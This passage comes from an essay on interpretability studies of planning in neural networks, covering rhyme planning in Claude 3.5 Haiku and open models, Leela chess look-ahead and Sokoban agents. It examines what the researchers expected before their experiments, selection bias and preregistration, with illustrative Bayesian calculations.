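| The second line ends in a rhyme | Both | Yes |
| "Habit" features matter only at the last word | Gemma 2 2B | Yes, it predicts this |
| "Rabbit" and "habit" features are active at the line break | Haiku | Partly, as associations with the first line |
| Suppressing "rabbit" there changes the middle of the line | Haiku | Partly, if "rabbit" also suggests related words |
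| Changing features there alters the last word's probability while the words between stay fixed | Haiku | No, if the choice depends only on the words already written |
| "Green", added there, becomes the last word without rhyming | Haiku | No |

Drift can't explain the fifth observation, because the visible words stay the same. The model may still read the line break when it chooses its last word, and an association stored there may affect the choice. Even so, the model would have kept a candidate for the ending since before the line began, which is most of what forward planning means.

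The "green" result is even harder to explain by saying that the added feature only made the word more likely in general. In that case, "green" would most probably have appeared at once, as "around" did in Jacopin's experiment on Gemma 2 2B. Instead, Haiku wrote a sensible line that ended in "green".

Improvisation explains everything that Nainani and colleagues observed in Gemma 2 2B for this couplet, and it requires fewer assumptions than supposing that the model had a plan their search missed.

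## What researchers expected before they looked

Anthropic's team, too, expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company wrote that its researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They expected a circuit with two parallel paths, one to make sure the last word of the line made sense and one to make sure it rhymed.

If that is right, wishful thinking is less likely to explain the result. But the company published this statement on 27 March 2025, the same day as the result, so it is a recollection rather than a forecast.

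### What Anthropic's team recalled

The other accounts of the team's expectation also date from the paper's publication or later. Lindsey and colleagues mention their improvisation hypothesis in the paper itself, and Perrigo's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* described the same expectation in *Time* magazine that day. Josh Batson, who leads Anthropic's work on circuits, gave more detail two months later in the podcast interview *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025). He said he had "sort of commissioned" the rhyme study to test the idea that Haiku writes as far as "starving" and only then looks for an animal that rhymes with "grab it". Emmanuel Ameisen, another author, said in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* that it was "a pretty big update" to learn that models look beyond the next token.

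These accounts agree, and the team says it expected a specific circuit, which is more than a general claim of surprise. But they all come from one team, since Perrigo presumably relied on its members. The team also had some reason to stress its surprise, because a surprising discovery makes a better story than an expected one. There is no known public record of the expectation from before the experiment.

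Batson also told Frazier and colleagues that the team chose poetry because it seemed an interesting place to find out how far models look ahead. A line has to rhyme and make sense, and a writer who doesn't think ahead can reach the end of it with no word that does both. The team could have chosen poetry and still expected improvisation, because the best place to test whether a model never plans is a task where planning would help it most. But the choice means that the team took the possibility of planning seriously and picked a task where planning was more likely than in ordinary prose.

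Researchers could reasonably guess at the time that language models improvised. In 2024 Wu and colleagues had found that a small GPT-2 model performed only slightly worse when its training did not reward it for preparing later words. But Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already reported signs of planning in language models and game-playing networks.

### What the chess and Sokoban teams expected

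Jenner expected to find search in Leela. In a post with colleagues about their paper, Jenner recalls hearing that OpenAI's language model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess well enough that it might need to search internally. Leela's policy network turned out to be much stronger, and Jenner felt "pretty convinced" that any network that good had to do something like search.

Jenner also estimates that about 35 per cent of the motivation for the project was to practise explaining complex algorithms inside networks, 10 per cent was to obtain an example of learned search, and 10 per cent was to find out whether search develops in networks that weren't designed for it. Much of the rest came from thinking the project would be fun and teach useful skills. Proving that Leela searches was therefore not the main aim, although Jenner believed that it did.

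Jenner was much less sure that the team could detect a search, because the network might be "too much of a mess". The experiments could therefore support Jenner's expectation that Leela searches but were unlikely to refute it, since Jenner could have blamed the mess if they found nothing.

Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for something much broader. They chose their definition of look-ahead mainly because it described what they could show Leela doing, so at least part of the paper's hypothesis was fitted to the results.

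The Sokoban teams had behavioural evidence to follow up, since Guez and colleagues had shown in 2019 that DRC agents solve more levels when they get extra time. They also had a theory from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, published the same year, in which Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. FAR AI's team reproduced the DRC partly because researchers had written a great deal about mesa-optimizers but had hardly any examples to study.

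In July 2024, the team called the DRC a mesa-optimizer. This was an expectation, since the team had so far published findings only about the network's behaviour, not its internals. The team deserves credit for tentatively concluding later that year that the DRC does not search, even though this fit poorly with its own label.

The theory was too general to predict what the teams found, such as path channels and routes that grow from both ends. It also required the network to represent its objective explicitly. Jenner and colleagues did not look for such a representation in Leela, and Jenner thinks it is probably absent.

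Bush and colleagues left open whether their agent planned, but they predicted the form a plan would take. Those predictions appear in the same paper and slides as the results, so outsiders cannot check when the team made them.

### A proposal written before the paper

The best-documented expectation is in the proposal Jim Maar posted on Manifund to fund the study of 23 open models. The page shows only relative dates, but Maar describes Anthropic's rhyme result as recent and requests money to run the experiments, so the proposal must date from after March 2025 and before most of the work was done.

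The proposal specifies 20 pairs of rhyme families, 20 test prompts for each family and six measures, including how often a line ends in the right rhyme and the regeneration test. In the paper, Maar and colleagues used the same number of pairs and test prompts, and both of these measures. They therefore did not devise the regeneration test, their main evidence that planning is universal, after seeing the full results.

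The proposal left other choices open. It lists 24 models, including two with 70 billion parameters, while the largest in the paper has 32 billion. It sets no score below which a model would count as not planning. Its stated goal is to provide evidence "to show that LLMs are doing implicit planning", and the only setback it discusses is that the paper might be rejected. Maar and colleagues had already steered rhymes successfully, so they had seen part of what they predicted. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had lightly supervised the project, also expected it to succeed and commented that it would be "a great result to show rigourously".

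A preregistration goes further than a proposal by fixing the hypotheses, data and analysis in a dated public plan before an experiment begins. None of the teams mentions one in its accounts of these projects, and the Manifund proposal is the closest thing to one.

In the table, "undocumented" means that there is no known public statement of what the team expected.

| Study and finding | Prior behavioural sign | Stated expectation and its date | Predicted or found while exploring | Intervention result | Reproduction |
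|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues: plans in a Sokoban agent's activations | Extra thinking time helped (2019) | Plan stored square by square; stated with the results, 2025 | Form of the plan predicted | Agent took the longer path in up to 99% of walking trials | By FAR AI, in another DRC |
| Taufeeque and colleagues: planning procedure in a Sokoban network's weights | Thinking time and pacing | A mesa-optimizer, July 2024; nothing documented about kernels | Mostly found while exploring | Editing box channels changed the move in 86% of cases | By the same team, in four more DRCs |
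| Jenner and colleagues: look-ahead in Leela | Strong play without external search | Something like search; recalled with the results, 2024 | Look-ahead expected, but not how much the follow-up's square mattered | Patching that square lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 | By Cruz and by Sandmann and colleagues, in the same network |
| Lindsey and colleagues: planned rhyme word in Haiku | None that improvisation couldn't explain | Improvisation; recalled with the results, March 2025 | Found while exploring | Line ended in the planted word in 70% of cases | None in Haiku, partial in two Gemma models |
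| Maar and colleagues: rhyme planning in open models | None; followed the Haiku study | Planning; proposal from 2025, before the paper | Predicted, after pilot results | Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models | Partly, by Ma and Rui |
| Ma and Rui: rhyme stored at the line break | None; followed the Haiku study | Undocumented | Unclear | Patching there changed 67% of rhymes in Gemma-3-27B | Agrees with steering by Maar and colleagues |
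| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*: planning for "an" and "is" in Qwen3 | Larger models chose the right form | Undocumented | Unclear | Boosting planned-word features made "an" more likely | None known |
| Nainani and colleagues: no plan found in Gemma 2 2B's carrot couplet | None; followed the Haiku study | Undocumented | Unclear | Suppressing "habit" features changed only the last word | Agrees with Jacopin's patching |

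### Why predicting in advance matters

A researcher predicts a result by stating it before seeing the data, and accommodates a result by fitting a hypothesis to data that already exist. The difference matters in practice because someone who has already seen the data can choose which cases to study, which features to follow and how large an effect has to be to count. If the data and the hypothesis are the same in both cases, the timing itself should not affect how well the data support the hypothesis.

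The choice of cases can matter a lot. In the chess study, the results became cleaner once the researchers filtered the puzzles, and a reader can't tell how many other filters would have seemed just as reasonable. Jenner also noticed that the experiments the team chose gave interesting results much more often by the end of the project. Jenner put this down partly to familiarity with Leela and the puzzles, but warned that working on one model for a long time might lead researchers to overfit to it.

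Researchers have even more freedom in choosing which features to examine. Haiku's transcoder has about 235 active features per token, or about 4,700 for a text of 20 tokens. Ameisen told Latent Space that it was easy to imagine "fooling yourself" when labelling them, and pointed to interventions as a way to check the labels.

Thresholds for success can also shift. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts. In a Stanford lecture on their work a few weeks later, Batson put the share at about 40 per cent, but he counted any prompt where the team could see "some non-trivial part" of what was happening. Both figures may be right, because they measure different things. Discussing the chess study, Filan asked how large an effect had to be to confirm the team's explanation. Jenner could say that the effects were often large where there were any, but he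 could not say that the team had set a minimum in advance.

A simple calculation shows why this freedom is a problem. Suppose that a test has a 5 per cent chance of producing a misleading effect in any one layer, and that a researcher tries 20 layers and reports the best. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one misleading effect would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Neighbouring layers usually hold similar information, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still be well above 5 per cent.

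Exploration also has advantages. In the Stanford lecture, Batson said a researcher can start an attribution graph in about a minute, without having to construct "a whole bunch of a priori hypotheses". A team that tested only its own hypotheses about rhyme might never have examined the line break. But a mechanism found through exploration has been fitted to the data, so it needs a separate test.

### Results that contradict the team's own expectation

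These worries arguably apply less to Haiku. If the researchers wanted or expected to find improvisation, their choices should have favoured it, yet they found a plan. This is a good argument about the first graph, because the team had no reason at that point to look for planned words at the line break.

The argument is weaker for everything the team did next. Seeing "rabbit" at the line break gave the researchers a new and more exciting hypothesis, and they chose the later poems, steering strengths and published examples with it in mind. They describe their case studies as a "biased sample" and tried to run validation experiments only after identifying a case of interest. That order is sensible, but it means readers mostly see validation for cases that already looked promising.

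Surprise can also result from selection. The rhyme study was one of about ten case studies, and the company wrote that the team was "often surprised". A research tool that sometimes gives misleading results will produce some surprising ones, and a team looking for noteworthy behaviour is more likely to follow those up. A claim that goes against expectation is less likely to reflect bias, but it needs more evidence than an expected one because it starts with a lower probability.

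### A worked example

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to put numbers on this. For a hypothesis and a new result,

odds after = odds before × P(result if true) / P(result if false)

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the studies. A researcher who expects improvisation gives a 20 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that a model regularly plans its rhymes. If it does, a graph of any one poem has a 60 per cent chance of showing a plan. If it does not, the graph still has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to show one.

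If the researcher picks one poem in advance and its graph shows a plan, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.05, or 12. The odds of the hypothesis then rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

Now suppose the researcher tries ten poems and publishes only a success. The published graph is the same, but a reader who knows how it was chosen learns only that at least one of the ten graphs showed a plan. That is almost certain if the model plans, but it has a probability of 0.40 (1 − 0.95¹⁰) even if the model doesn't. The ratio falls to 2.5 and the probability of the hypothesis to 38 per cent.

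Before intervening on the published poem, the researcher then writes down which features they will suppress, how strongly, and which word should replace the original rhyme. The predicted word has a 70 per cent chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. If the researcher instead tries five settings and reports the best result, they are much more likely to report a success even though the hypothesis is false.

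| What the reader learns | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one poem chosen in advance shows a plan | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 75% |
| At least one of ten poems shows a plan | 0.9999 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 38% |
| The same, and an intervention fixed in advance works | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 90% |
| The same, but only the best of five interventions is known to work | 0.998 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 73% |

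The last two rows both start from 38 per cent. An intervention specified beforehand more than makes up for the selection of the poem, while a flexible one returns the reader to roughly the confidence that a single poem chosen in advance would have given.

Reporting the failures helps even more. If the researcher disclosed that five of the ten graphs showed a plan, the ratio would be about 3,300, because five misleading graphs in ten would be extremely unlikely. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that about half of their poems had features for planned words, though they did not give the number of poems. This partial disclosure puts them in a much better position than the researcher who publishes only a success.

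However, the figure of 3,300 assumes that errors in the graphs are independent. If a flaw in the transcoder made words associated with the first line look like plans, it could affect half the poems at once, and adding more poems would not expose it. Interventions on Haiku itself help guard against such a flaw. The test that planted words in 25 random poems also avoids selecting only successes, because its success rate includes the failures.

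### Predicting planning and predicting an intervention

Anthropic's team was wrong about whether the network planned, but did much better at predicting what would happen when someone changed the supposed plan. Jenner's expectation that Leela searches has not been confirmed, but the experiments showed that Leela's choice depends on information about later moves.

The prediction that a model plans is weak, because many results could confirm it, such as a decoded rhyme sound, an early choice of "an" or a complete route through a puzzle. A prediction about an intervention can fail in more obvious ways. Suppressing "rabbit" in Haiku should have made the model end the line with "habit", the other candidate in the graph, and it did. The model could easily have produced some other word or nonsense.

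The results of other interventions on the same couplet are easier to explain than to predict. When the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme with "it", Haiku produced endings such as "blabber", "grabber" and "salad bar". In the lecture, Batson attributed this to the "ab" sound still being represented. This is plausible, since the full graph contains features for that sound, but a similar explanation could have been given for many other words. Perrigo reports another ending from this experiment, "jaguar", which fits the explanation less well. When the team suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit", Haiku wrote "crabbit", according to Latent Space. That is consistent with the model losing its planned words but keeping the rhyme, though nobody is known to have predicted it.

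A listener at the lecture asked whether any convincing graphs had failed when the team tested them. Batson said that the best ones had worked, that there were some small failures, and that the team had perhaps been lucky. His answer would be stronger evidence if the researchers had rated each graph before testing it and published all the ratings. Readers could then work out how often a convincing graph turns out to be right.

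Some of the most exact predictions about a proposed mechanism come from the Sokoban studies, including the link between corridor length and thinking time and the repair that let the network solve larger boards. Neither team is known to have published these predictions beforehand, but FAR AI released its network, so anyone can write down a prediction for a new level before testing it.

Earlier work can also partly serve as a preregistration for later studies. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the chess experiments on puzzles that Leela fails, the original paper had already fixed which square to patch and which attention weight to cut. They could still choose the puzzles, but they had much less freedom than the first team in what to measure. The Haiku study similarly limited Jacopin's choices by identifying the line break as the place to test.
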